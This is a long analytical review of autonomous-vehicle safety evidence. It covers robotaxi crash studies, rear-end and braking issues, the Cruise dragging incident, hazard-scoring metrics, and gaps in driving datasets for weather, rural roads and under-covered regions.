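Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, and Teoh and Kidd have also written a research checklist with Waymo staff. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 of the crashes to the police. The automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor to 23 of these (14%). Among driverless cars, the share was 22% (nine crashes) for Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, and 16% (ten crashes) for Waymo. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be chance.

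A crash report that records who hit whom doesn't always establish who caused the crash. In the 53 front-to-rear crashes among the 159, the automated vehicle struck another vehicle in three, but the researchers considered it a likely or possible contributor in seven. It may therefore have contributed to at least four crashes in which it didn't strike the other vehicle.

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag.

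| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo car from elsewhere | 12 |
| Someone ran into a moving Waymo car in another way | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo car | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear fault | 4 |

The third row includes three drivers who turned left across a Waymo car's path and four who crossed into its lane from the opposite direction. One of the two crashes in which the Waymo car touched nothing was among the most serious. The car, which was not permitted to use freeways, created the hazard when it drove onto US 101 because of a routing error and stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it, but the fifth collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m).

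Drivers who run red lights or stop signs are involved in a small share of robotaxi crashes. Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026) compared 555 Waymo and Cruise crashes with 39,270 crashes of ordinary cars in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison study with US government funding. They report that another driver ran a red light or stop sign in 2.2% of the automated cars' crashes, compared with 1.2% of the others, and conclude that automated cars should anticipate such drivers better.

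The data only weakly support that conclusion. Automated cars cause few crashes themselves, so other drivers' errors make up a larger share of the total. The figure is also doubtful, because the study's own list of common crash sequences includes 21 such cases, which would be 3.8%. A comparison per mile driven through junctions would be much more informative.

### Does unexpected braking cause rear-end crashes?

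Drivers often hit automated cars from behind, and some researchers blame the cars' own braking. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, examined more than 200 crashes at three companies over two years. Nearly half were rear-end crashes into the driverless car, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. Cummings argued that phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't there, contributed to many of them.

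In August 2024, Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 robotaxis because they could brake hard unexpectedly. Understanding AI found two crashes in which drivers hit Waymo cars that may have braked for no real hazard. One of the cars had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. A third driver hit a Waymo car that had braked for a real dog.

Hesitation can surprise the driver behind as well. Among the crashes that Andriola and colleagues grouped as turns, 89% of those on right turns and 83% of those on left turns were rear-end crashes. In one, a Waymo car set off on a green light, then stopped for oncoming traffic, and the car behind ran into it at about 5 mph (8 km/h). Ordinary cars that crash while turning more often collide with a vehicle coming from another direction. In another group of 22 crashes, a driver typically cut in front of the automated car, which slowed, and the car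 behind hit it. The researchers found no matching group among ordinary cars.

But most of the automated cars hit from behind weren't braking at the time. In an analysis from inside NHTSA, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 446 rear-end crashes up to June 2025. Another vehicle hit the automated one in 97% of them. Of the driverless vehicles hit this way, 78% had stopped, 13% were moving at a steady lower speed and 9% were slowing down. In the newsletter's sample, half of the 48 rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo car was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

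Those figures don't rule out that the automated cars were partly at fault. They count a vehicle as stopped even if it stopped abruptly a second before being hit, whether or not it had a good reason to stop. A better test would compare how often other drivers rear-end automated cars and ordinary cars per mile driven.

Teoh and colleagues compared how often other drivers rear-end Waymo's driverless cars and human-driven cars, excluding freeways. In two-vehicle crashes serious enough to report to the police, Waymo cars were rear-ended 0.26 times per million miles, 40% below the rate of 0.43 for human-driven cars. With only 13 such Waymo crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the true rate could be about the same as for human-driven cars but is unlikely to be much higher.

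The study leaves out minor bumps, which may account for most of the harm caused by hesitation. Its comparison also doesn't fully match the streets and speeds, and nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower. Developers should reduce unexpected braking and stopping, which cause some rear-end crashes, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often than cars driven by humans. The same comparison isn't possible for companies that don't publish their mileage.

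### The Cruise crash and the second hazard

One driver's collision can put a person in the path of another car. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. According to Carrier Management (2024), the first collision happened in the adjacent lane, about one car length ahead. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it.

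The car then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m), dragging her. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, traced this to three errors, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. It classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The woman survived with serious injuries.

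Pulling over is a standard example of a minimal risk condition, but here it caused a second injury. Koopman (2024) concludes that a robotaxi has to recognise and respond to a crash beside it, because the people and vehicles involved may enter its lane. Koopman also concludes that after a collision of its own, a robotaxi needs accurate information about what is around and underneath it before it moves, and that a fixed routine for reaching safety can fail in a complicated scene.

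Cruise says that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that an outside law firm found that staff had not set out to deceive regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

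Staying still can also be the wrong response. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a Waymo car travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h) and got out while it was still moving. The car braked hard but rolled onto his foot at 4 mph, then stayed there for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted it off. His foot wasn't broken. The Cruise car should have stayed still and the Waymo car should have moved, but the right choice in each case depended on knowing that a person was under the car. Sensors that cover the space beneath the car would help, as would a remote worker who can see the scene and talk to the people there within seconds.

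## Measuring how hazardous a scene is

Fog, ice, a hidden child and a drunk driver create different kinds of danger, so comparing them requires a common measure. A hazard score calculated during a drive could prompt an automated car to slow down or hand over to its driver, and could help engineers find the few hazardous seconds in months of recordings. Crash records can show afterwards which conditions were dangerous, as long as engineers know how far the cars drove in each.

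### Scores based on movement

Time to collision, measured in seconds, is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. The calculation assumes that both keep their speed and course, so it does not identify narrow misses.

Post-encroachment time measures narrow misses directly. It is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another arriving there. It is known only after the encounter is over, so it is better suited to analysing recordings than to deciding when to brake.

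Worst-case time to collision is the earliest moment at which two road users could touch if both moved in the most dangerous way their acceleration allows. In simplified form it is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\lVert p + v t \rVert \le r + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2)\,t^2$$

where $p$ and $v$ are their relative position and velocity, $a_1$ and $a_2$ their greatest accelerations, and $r$ an allowance for their size. Guo and colleagues describe its purpose as picking out the most critical moments of a test drive, so that engineers have less data to store. A high value is reassuring, but on a busy street nearly everyone nearby has a low one.

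Collision probability takes in the predicted paths of the car and another road user. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the car follows path $i$ while the other follows path $j$, then

$$P = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the two paths collide and 0 if they don't.

These scores can disagree sharply. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is travelling at 50 km/h and is 30 m from the line along which a woman is crossing at 1.5 m/s. She has to walk another 2.7 m to leave the car's path, which will take her 1.8 seconds. The car will reach the line she is walking along after 2.16 seconds.

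| Score | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Infinite | Both keep their speed |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.36 s | Both keep their speed |
| Worst-case time to collision | 1.6 s | Each can accelerate at 3 m/s² in any direction |
| Collision probability | 11% | Her speed varies around 1.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s |

Time to collision indicates no danger, yet if the pedestrian slowed to 1.2 m/s, the car would hit her unless it braked. Collision probability is the most useful of the four measures for a planner because it can be weighed against delay, but it is only as accurate as the predictions it is based on. Halving the assumed variation in her walking speed cuts the probability from 11% to 0.6%.

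None of these scores accounts for a person the sensors have missed. Guo and colleagues also object to the habit of reducing a continuous score to "safe" or "hazardous", because this discards information and makes the result depend on the chosen threshold.

### Scores that predict the software's own errors

A scene that one driving system handles easily may defeat another, so some researchers try to predict when a particular system will fail. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a score of this kind and called it scene drivability. They split about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts and worked as follows:

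1. On one part, they trained a network to predict a human driver's steering angle and speed from four camera frames and the car's recent movements.
2. They ran it on another part and marked a failure wherever its steering or speed differed from the human's by more than a threshold.
3. They trained a second network to predict, from the same inputs, whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.
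4. They tested both networks on the remaining part.

In the test, a human took over in the scenes that the second network rated most hazardous. When the human drove a quarter of the time, this approach improved safety, compared with handing over at regular intervals, by 19% with the strictest thresholds (5° and 2 km/h) and by 154% with the loosest (10° and 5 km/h).

The definition of failure is the weak point, because it counts going straight where the human turned left as a failure, even though that may be safe. The driving network did badly at intersections partly because it had no route to indicate whether the human was about to turn. Two seconds is also short notice for a driver who has to look up and brake.

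Guo and colleagues objected more broadly that the score depends heavily on the driving model and gives almost no insight into what makes a scene hazardous. Hecker and colleagues had acknowledged both problems. The dependence on the model is arguably the smaller one, because the score should reflect a car's own limits rather than another car's. The missing explanation matters more, because a car should respond differently to a narrowing road than to glare.

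Newer methods aim to predict danger directly instead of disagreement with a human driver. Lu and colleagues cite two from 2025 in their survey. CATPlan (Xiong, Liu and colleagues) predicts collisions for driving systems run end to end by a single network, and RiskNet (Liu, Huang and colleagues) forecasts risk in rare situations, accounting for how road users affect one another.

Language models could supply the missing explanation, but they do not yet do so reliably in bad weather. Many of the models that Yan and colleagues tested on the K-Radar recordings chose cautious actions but could not identify the source of the danger. Even a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the rating.

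### How well scores predict real crashes

A score can do well in tests without predicting crashes. Hecker and colleagues tested their score on recordings of people driving, so their results show how well it predicts departures from what the human driver did rather than collisions.

Crashes are also so rare that even an accurate score would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a score catches 90% of the scenes that lead to a crash and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. If one scene in 100,000 leads to a crash, only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real. A car can slow slightly at each alarm, but it can't brake hard or call for its driver every time.

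### Crashes at dusk, in rain and while turning

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find out which conditions are worst for automated cars. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 Californian crashes of Level 4 vehicles with five crashes of ordinary cars on the same type of road, at the same or a nearby place, and at a similar time of day and week. They then compared how common each condition was in the two groups.

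| Condition | Odds ratio, automated to human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |

The paper presents these ratios as differences in the chance of a crash, but the data can't show that because they include only crashes. A ratio of 5.25 means that dawn or dusk was more common among the automated cars' crashes than among the matched human ones. If robotaxis did far more of their driving at dusk, the ratio would be high even if they were no worse at it. The low figure for rain could likewise mean that companies kept their test cars parked when it rained. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that the imbalance in exposure rules out a direct comparison.

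The dusk result is also reversed in the researchers' full dataset, which includes Level 2 cars. There, dawn and dusk account for 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 4.9% of the human drivers' crashes. The unmatched shares for rain (11% and 5%) also contradict the matched result. The researchers had matched crashes by time of day, which should have removed most of the difference in daylight. The remaining difference may reflect the season, imprecise matching, or differences in how companies and police describe the light.

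In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid argued that the data don't describe the driving systems in detail or what went wrong in each crash, so they can't confirm the paper's suggestion that changing light confuses sensors. The finding is a reason to test cars at dusk, but it is weak evidence that they are dangerous then.

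A newer analysis, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), seems to contradict the turning result. It used a language model to sort federal crash reports from every operator into standard crash types, then compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23–0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19–0.56.

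Both turning results could be true. Andriola and colleagues found that most of the automated cars' turning crashes were rear-end collisions, so turning may be common in the records even though few of these cars turn into oncoming traffic. Jang's single-vehicle result is firmer than Jang's turning result. A check that didn't rely on the language model supported the turning result in the comparison with the national sample, but not after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the places where robotaxis drive.

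Jang also shows how the federal data can mislead. Tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, although the automated car is usually the one that gets hit. Operators apparently tow any car that can't resume driving, regardless of damage, so towing is a poor measure of how serious a robotaxi crash is.

### Comparing fleets with human drivers

Crash rates per mile are more informative than shares of crashes, but Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Two recent comparisons use that mileage, one by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger at the insurer-funded IIHS and one by Waymo itself.

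| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer | Not a headline figure |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Not compared | 95% fewer |
| Human injury-crash rate in San Francisco, per million miles | 1.3 | 6.7 |
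| Freeways | Excluded | Excluded |
| Adjusted for district within each city | No | Yes |
| Adjusted for time of day or weather | No | No |

The overall injury figures agree closely, but the two injury-crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco differ fivefold. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and added an estimate for injury crashes unreported to the police. Its approach is better in principle, because dense districts have more crashes. Even against the institute's lower benchmark, Waymo's cars had about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

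Crashes of driverless cars injure people less often than crashes of human-driven cars, partly because many driverless cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the gap.

Comparing robotaxis with all human drivers also means comparing them with old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that used recent car models with modern driver assistance as a benchmark. Compared with those cars, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

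Zipper (2026) took the sceptical view in January in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The institute's July study makes that view hard to maintain for injury crashes of Waymo cars on city streets, but it is still fair for other companies' fleets and for deaths. At the human rate, about 1.1 fatal crash involvements would be expected over the institute's 50 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of recording none.

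### Why mileage in each condition matters

Neither comparison gives a crash rate for rain, fog or darkness. Waymo says that comparing drivers in the same places implicitly accounts for many conditions, but that human mileage data are annual averages that can't be split by time of day. None of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets much snow.

Teoh and colleagues divided the crashes in each condition by the miles driven in all conditions. On this measure, Waymo's cars had 74% fewer daylight crashes than human drivers, but only 52% fewer in the dark. The cars may lose some of their advantage at night, or they may just do a larger share of their driving then than people do. If people did a quarter of their driving in the dark and Waymo's cars did 38%, the cars' advantage would be the same by day and night. The wet-road figures are even less useful, because they include only two Waymo crashes.

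A crash-free record in a rare condition is also limited evidence of safety. If crashes happen at random at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/n$. A million crash-free miles in fog therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below three per million miles.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in all conditions, so a million miles without an injury crash would be just enough to show that a fleet has a lower rate. The benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles in fog without one to show the same. If 1% of Waymo's driving were in fog, it would have 2.7 million such miles.

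Researchers can estimate how hazardous a scene is sooner by counting events that are more common than crashes, such as emergency braking. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, studied emergency braking by driverless taxis in China alongside Californian crash reports and a survey, and found adverse environments among the recurring risk factors. However, hard braking doesn't always indicate danger, because a car may also brake hard when its software is overly cautious.

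Developers can simulate as many miles as they want in any condition. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs of simulated traffic and estimated one crash every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The test gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of fog or darkness. A simulated crash rate for fog would be only as reliable as the simulated sensors.

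### Do hazards add or multiply?

Whether the effects of two hazards add up depends on what one measures. They do for stopping distance. If rain lowers the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5 and darkness delays recognition by half a second, each lengthens the stopping distance at 50 km/h by about 7 m, and together they lengthen it by about 14 m. The speed at which the car would hit a pedestrian changes much less evenly. The table shows this speed for a pedestrian who comes into view 27 m ahead, and for one who comes into view only 20 m ahead because a van hid them until then.

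| Conditions | In view at 27 m | In view at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | Stops | Stops |
| Rain | Stops | 29 km/h |
| Darkness | Stops | 35 km/h |
| Rain and darkness | 29 km/h | 42 km/h |

At 27 m, neither rain nor darkness causes a collision alone, but the two together do. The van on a dry day does not cause one by itself either. Each hazard reduces the safety margin, and the car hits someone only when no margin is left. Testing hazards one at a time could therefore miss collisions that occur only when hazards combine.

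If two sensors back each other up and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a pedestrian is the product of their miss rates. Suppose a camera misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night, while a radar misses 5% with a dry cover and 30% with a wet one. Both miss the same person 0.25% of the time on a dry day. Night or a wet cover alone raises this to 1.5%, and the two together raise it to 9%, 36 times the dry-day rate.

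Measurements of such combinations are scarce, but Li and colleagues tested camera-based detectors on both adults and children, by day and at night. The detectors missed 18.8% of adults by day, 37.7% of adults at night and 41.3% of children by day. If the effects of darkness and of being a child added, the detectors would miss 60% of children at night, and if the effects multiplied, they would miss 83%. They actually missed 63%, but the night images included only about 70 children, so the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 11 points. The result rules out multiplying but does not prove that the effects add.

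Published crash data for automated cars can't yet show whether the odds of a crash multiply when hazards combine. Abdel-Aty and Ding assume that they do without testing it, since their model lists no combined effects. Even Waymo has driven few miles in rain at night. If 5% of its 271 million miles were rainy and 30% were dark, independently of each other, about 4 million would be both. At the average human rate, that distance would produce 1.4 crashes that injured a pedestrian, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have a one-in-four chance of having no such crashes.

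## Which hazards have been studied least

A hazard can be under-studied in several ways. Researchers may have published few papers on it, or many papers but few recordings that others can use. They may have tested their methods only in simulation, or reported good average results but few results for the cases that matter most, such as detecting children at night.

These gaps don't always occur together. There are public recordings of driving in snow, and many filters and detectors designed for it, yet in October 2025 Waymo did not claim that its driverless cars could handle snow. Police officers direct traffic in every city with robotaxis, but there is very little public data on their gestures.

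Companies may have studied some of these hazards privately. Waymo, for example, has tested its cars in snow but has published little about the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a hazard with little published research is also poorly understood within the companies.

### What the surveys counted

In 2018, Guo and colleagues listed 45 free driving datasets that were recorded by sensors on vehicles on public roads and included camera or lidar data. Two-thirds varied in at least one of four respects: weather, season, night driving and illumination. Only two, Mapillary Vistas and NEXET, varied in all four. Both consisted of images from drivers around the world, which are useful for recognising objects but not for learning how those objects move.

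The number of driving datasets has grown greatly. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found about 645 papers since 2012 that introduced new real-world driving data (they give both 642 and 647). To find them, they gathered more than 26,000 papers citing at least one of five popular datasets, used a language model to pick out candidates from titles and abstracts, and checked those by hand. This search would miss a regional dataset whose creators cited none of the five.

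Most of these datasets have few or no citations. Download links break, file formats differ, and many datasets are too small to train on alone. Yoo and colleagues concede that some may also be unpopular because they are of poor quality.

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* gives the most useful breakdown by hazard, based on 78 datasets. Of these, 16 cover traffic accidents, 12 cover road damage and 11 cover vulnerable road users, but only five cover adverse conditions, three cover obstacles and one covers the gestures of traffic police. The survey is limited to camera-based perception, so it leaves out research on planning. It also classifies general-purpose datasets by their main use, so a dataset with some rainy scenes may not count as one on adverse conditions.

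Beigi and Park's review gives a rough picture of which weather researchers have tried to overcome. Of the 95 works cited in its table of methods, 52 deal with rain, 43 with fog or haze, 11 with snow, one with smoke and one with dirt on the lens, and some deal with more than one of these. None is listed under sandstorms, hail or glare. The review doesn't set out a search procedure, so these numbers describe only the papers it collected.

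Deshmukh and colleagues searched four databases for work published between January 2010 and January 2022 and narrowed 183 papers to 39. Of the 47 dangerous situations they found, 13 involved the environment. A blocked view accounted for ten of those, road conditions for two and poor light for one.

### The 2018 gaps today

Neither of the newer dataset surveys repeats the 2018 count of datasets that vary in all four respects. Some recent datasets are designed to cover more conditions, but usually in few places. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents 11.8 hours of recordings made in three German cities between summer 2025 and spring 2026 to capture the seasons. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a small dataset that combines six weather and lighting conditions with four kinds of route, one of them rural. *CROWD* (2026), which introduces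 a worldwide collection of dashcam videos, notes that earlier datasets on seasons or winter driving tend to repeat the same routes or stay within one region.

Night and rain are now common in popular datasets, but *All You Need for Object Detection* finds that fewer identify fog, snow, glare or reflections from wet roads. The gap is wider in datasets for vehicles that share sensor data. Most of these show clear weather and good light, according to *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

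Recordings may contain rare conditions that nobody can find. Yoo and colleagues used AI models that interpret images to label the weather in 800 frames from the *Seeing Through Fog* recordings. The model that performed best at night recognised dense fog in 96% of the daytime frames that contained it, but light fog in only 9% of the night-time frames that contained it. A developer who used this model to search for light fog at night would miss most of the relevant frames.

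Guo and colleagues also warned that research on road layout was almost entirely urban, and that rural and unmapped roads were poorly understood. The imbalance persists, as only five of the 78 datasets in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* state that they include rural areas, though others may do so without saying. The survey lists detecting unsurfaced roads among the tasks still to be explored, and gives no count for unmapped roads. Robotaxis add little evidence about rural driving because they operate mainly in cities. Yoo and colleagues report that Waymo served 11 US metropolitan areas or regions in May 2026.

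There is now more data on damaged roads, but it is less clear whether the same is true of damaged lane markings. In 2018 Guo and colleagues knew of only one dataset that labelled damage to the road surface. The newer survey lists 12, nearly all close-up images of cracks and potholes, which suit road inspection better than driving. It also lists nine datasets on lane markings but gives no separate count for worn or missing markings. In one of the largest, OpenLane, three common types of line make up about 90% of the labels.

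Research on unexpected objects has advanced, as Mask2Anomaly's high scores on unfamiliar objects and obstacles showed. The survey lists three datasets on obstacles and five on objects outside the usual categories, but only two datasets label each unfamiliar object separately. A car that meets a crate in its lane and a cow on the verge needs to tell them apart, because the crate is blocking the lane and the cow might walk into the road. The survey gives no count for animals or for sudden obstructions such as falling trees.

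Cyclists are still studied less than pedestrians. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* places them among the least explored subjects and notes that many datasets treat riders as a kind of pedestrian. Deshmukh and colleagues describe nine typical situations involving pedestrian behaviour and five involving cyclist behaviour. That review has no separate category for motorcyclists, but its search terms didn't include them, so their absence is weak evidence of a gap in the literature.

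The 2018 survey's last two concerns were how hazards affect one another and how different kinds of road user interact. Progress is easier to see on interactions between road users. The 2025 survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* reports that software that forecasts several road users together has become the norm in recent benchmarks, although the survey doesn't count datasets of this kind. Work on combined hazards remains scarce, even though bad weather routinely reduces both visibility and grip. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reports that field evaluations consistently identify this combination as a main barrier to driving outside fair weather.

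### Hazards beyond the 2018 list

Floods do not appear in the topic list of the 78-dataset survey or in Beigi and Park's table of weather methods. Beigi and Park discuss poor drainage, but mainly because water and mud hide lane markings, which is a different problem from judging whether water is too deep to cross.

Researchers have studied airborne dust and smoke mostly as sensor problems. *4D mmWave Radar in Adverse Environments for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, mentions radar research in mines. Driving through a dust storm on a public highway is harder, because the drivers behind may see nothing either. Beigi and Park consider sandstorms, strong light and dirty sensors underexplored. They cite work on how hail weakens radar signals and warn that it can damage camera lenses, but their table lists no method for driving in hail.

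Wind is easy to overlook because it is mainly a control problem, and a camera can't record it directly. A crosswind of 72 km/h pushes on the side of a van with a force of roughly

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho A u^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.2 \times 10 \times 20^2 = 2{,}400\ \text{N}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of air in kg/m³, $A$ is the area of the van's side in square metres and $u$ is the wind speed in metres per second. If the van weighs two tonnes, its tyres can resist over six times that force on dry asphalt, but only about 2,000 N on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1. The van would start to slide even if its sensors worked perfectly. Surveys of camera datasets would not reveal how much research exists on this.

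The same surveys have no separate category for wheelchair users. Liu and colleagues' outdoor recordings of volunteers with mobility aids are a start, but they don't show how often robotaxis detect wheelchair users in traffic or how accurately the vehicles predict those users' paths.

The largest gap may be geographic. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* identifies the countries where 59 of its datasets were recorded. Counted once for each country they cover, these datasets give totals of 52 for Europe, 29 for Asia (19 of them from China), 22 for North America and three for Oceania. None come from Africa, South America or Central Asia. Yet 92% of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, according to World Health Organization figures cited in the survey.

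Yoo and colleagues' wider search found data from nearly 50 countries on every inhabited continent, so the missing regions do have some data. But researchers seldom use most of the data the search found. China has produced the most datasets, while those from the United States and Germany receive the most citations.

Yoo and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5, a recent driving model, on neglected types of data, including recordings from India and from bad weather in northern Europe. It misread traffic lights and gave priority to the wrong road users. These are selected examples with no error rates, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

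### Research compared with recorded failures

In the table below, figures out of 78 or 59 come from *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, and the numbers of works come from Beigi and Park. "Not covered" means these surveys have no entry for the hazard, though research on it may exist. The last column draws on NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility and on Waymo's recalls and federal investigations of 2025 and 2026, so it omits other companies' failures.

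| Hazard | Public datasets | Tested methods | Real-road evidence | Known field failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Many | 52 works | Regular robotaxi service, but no crash rate for rain | None for rain alone |
| Fog | Several | 43 works | Sensor recordings, but no crash rate | Tesla investigation |
| Snow | Several | 11 works | Sensor recordings and Waymo test drives | None |
| Glare | Few | None in the table of methods | Little | Tesla investigation |
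| Dust and smoke | Not covered | 1 work, on smoke | Waymo says it handles sandstorms, but gives no figures | Tesla investigation, for dust |
| Hail and wind | Not covered | None for hail; wind not covered | Not covered | None |
| Ice | Not covered | Grip estimates from tyres and cameras | Finnish drives, with little clear ice | None |
| Floods | Not covered | Waymo software update, no published test | Cars stranded in several cities | Waymo recall |
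| Roadworks | Several | Detection and path prediction on recorded drives | Waymo freeway service | Two Waymo recalls |
| Debris and animals | 3 of 78 on obstacles, 5 on unfamiliar objects | High scores on small image sets | Little | Waymo recall for chains and gates |
| Police directing traffic | 1 of 78 | Gesture recognition, partly with actors | One known collision | Waymo recall |
| Stopped school buses | Not covered | Waymo software correction | Violations continued after it | Waymo recall and query |
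| Hidden pedestrians | Several, mostly partial occlusion | Planners, nearly all in simulation | Santa Monica collision | Waymo investigation |
| Cyclists and motorcyclists | Few | Often grouped with pedestrians | 82% fewer cyclist-injury crashes, by Waymo's count | None |
| Wheelchair users | Few | Seven detectors, on volunteers | Not covered | None |
| Dangerous drivers | 16 of 78 on accidents | Game-based planners and replayed crashes | Robotaxi crash reports | None as the main subject |
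| Rural roads | 5 of 78 | Not counted | Little from robotaxis | None |
| Africa, South America, Central Asia | None of 59 | Not counted | Not covered | Outside US records |

The hazards that researchers study most only partly match those behind recorded failures. Tesla's crashes in fog, glare and dust show that poor visibility deserves the research it gets. But Waymo's six recalls in the table concern chains and gates, school buses, floods, closed lanes and police signals, not visibility in rain, fog or snow.

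In three of the six, those for floods, school buses and police signals, the car detected what mattered but responded wrongly. Yan and colleagues point out that most published research on bad weather treats it as a sensing problem, testing detection and related tasks, and leaves its effect on decisions largely unexplored.

Funding has also gone to the familiar conditions. ROADVIEW, a four-year European project with a budget of €9.7 million, worked on automated driving in rain, fog and snow. It presented its results in August 2026, according to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*.

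Researchers may still have chosen well despite this mismatch. Waymo's cars may have few recalls for fog because earlier research on fog worked. They have none for snow partly because they have carried so few passengers in it. Recalls also depend on what a regulator notices, and nearly all of these come from one company in a few American cities. A hazard with no recorded failures may be harmless, rare, or outside the conditions the cars are allowed to drive in.

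The case for more public research is strongest for police directions, floods, temporary closures and school buses, because all four have caused trouble in ordinary service and outsiders have little or no data for testing remedies. The case for studying hail and strong wind is weaker, because nobody has yet shown that they cause many failures.

### Can simulation fill the gaps?

The three main ways to create a rare scene are to build it by hand in a simulator, alter a real recording, or reconstruct a real event so that a simulated car can drive through it. Simulation is already a source of public crash data. Of the 16 accident datasets in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, three come from simulators and 13 use online videos.

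Altering recordings lets researchers change the weather and nothing else. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) adds fog, rain, falling snow, snow on the ground and low light to real street images, at two strengths each and in selected pairs and triples. This gives 103 versions of every scene, including the clear original. Testing every combination of the five effects at all nine levels in the experimental grid would take $9^5$, or 59,049, versions. The traffic stays the same in every version, whereas real drivers slow down in snow and pedestrians walk round the drifts.

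That limitation also affects how testers define a mistake. Guo and colleagues describe two early studies that changed the weather in driving images and reported thousands of errors by networks that steer a car. Both assumed that a car should drive much the same way in any weather. That assumption is reasonable for steering along a bend, but a car that kept the same speed on snow would pass the test even though it might leave the road.

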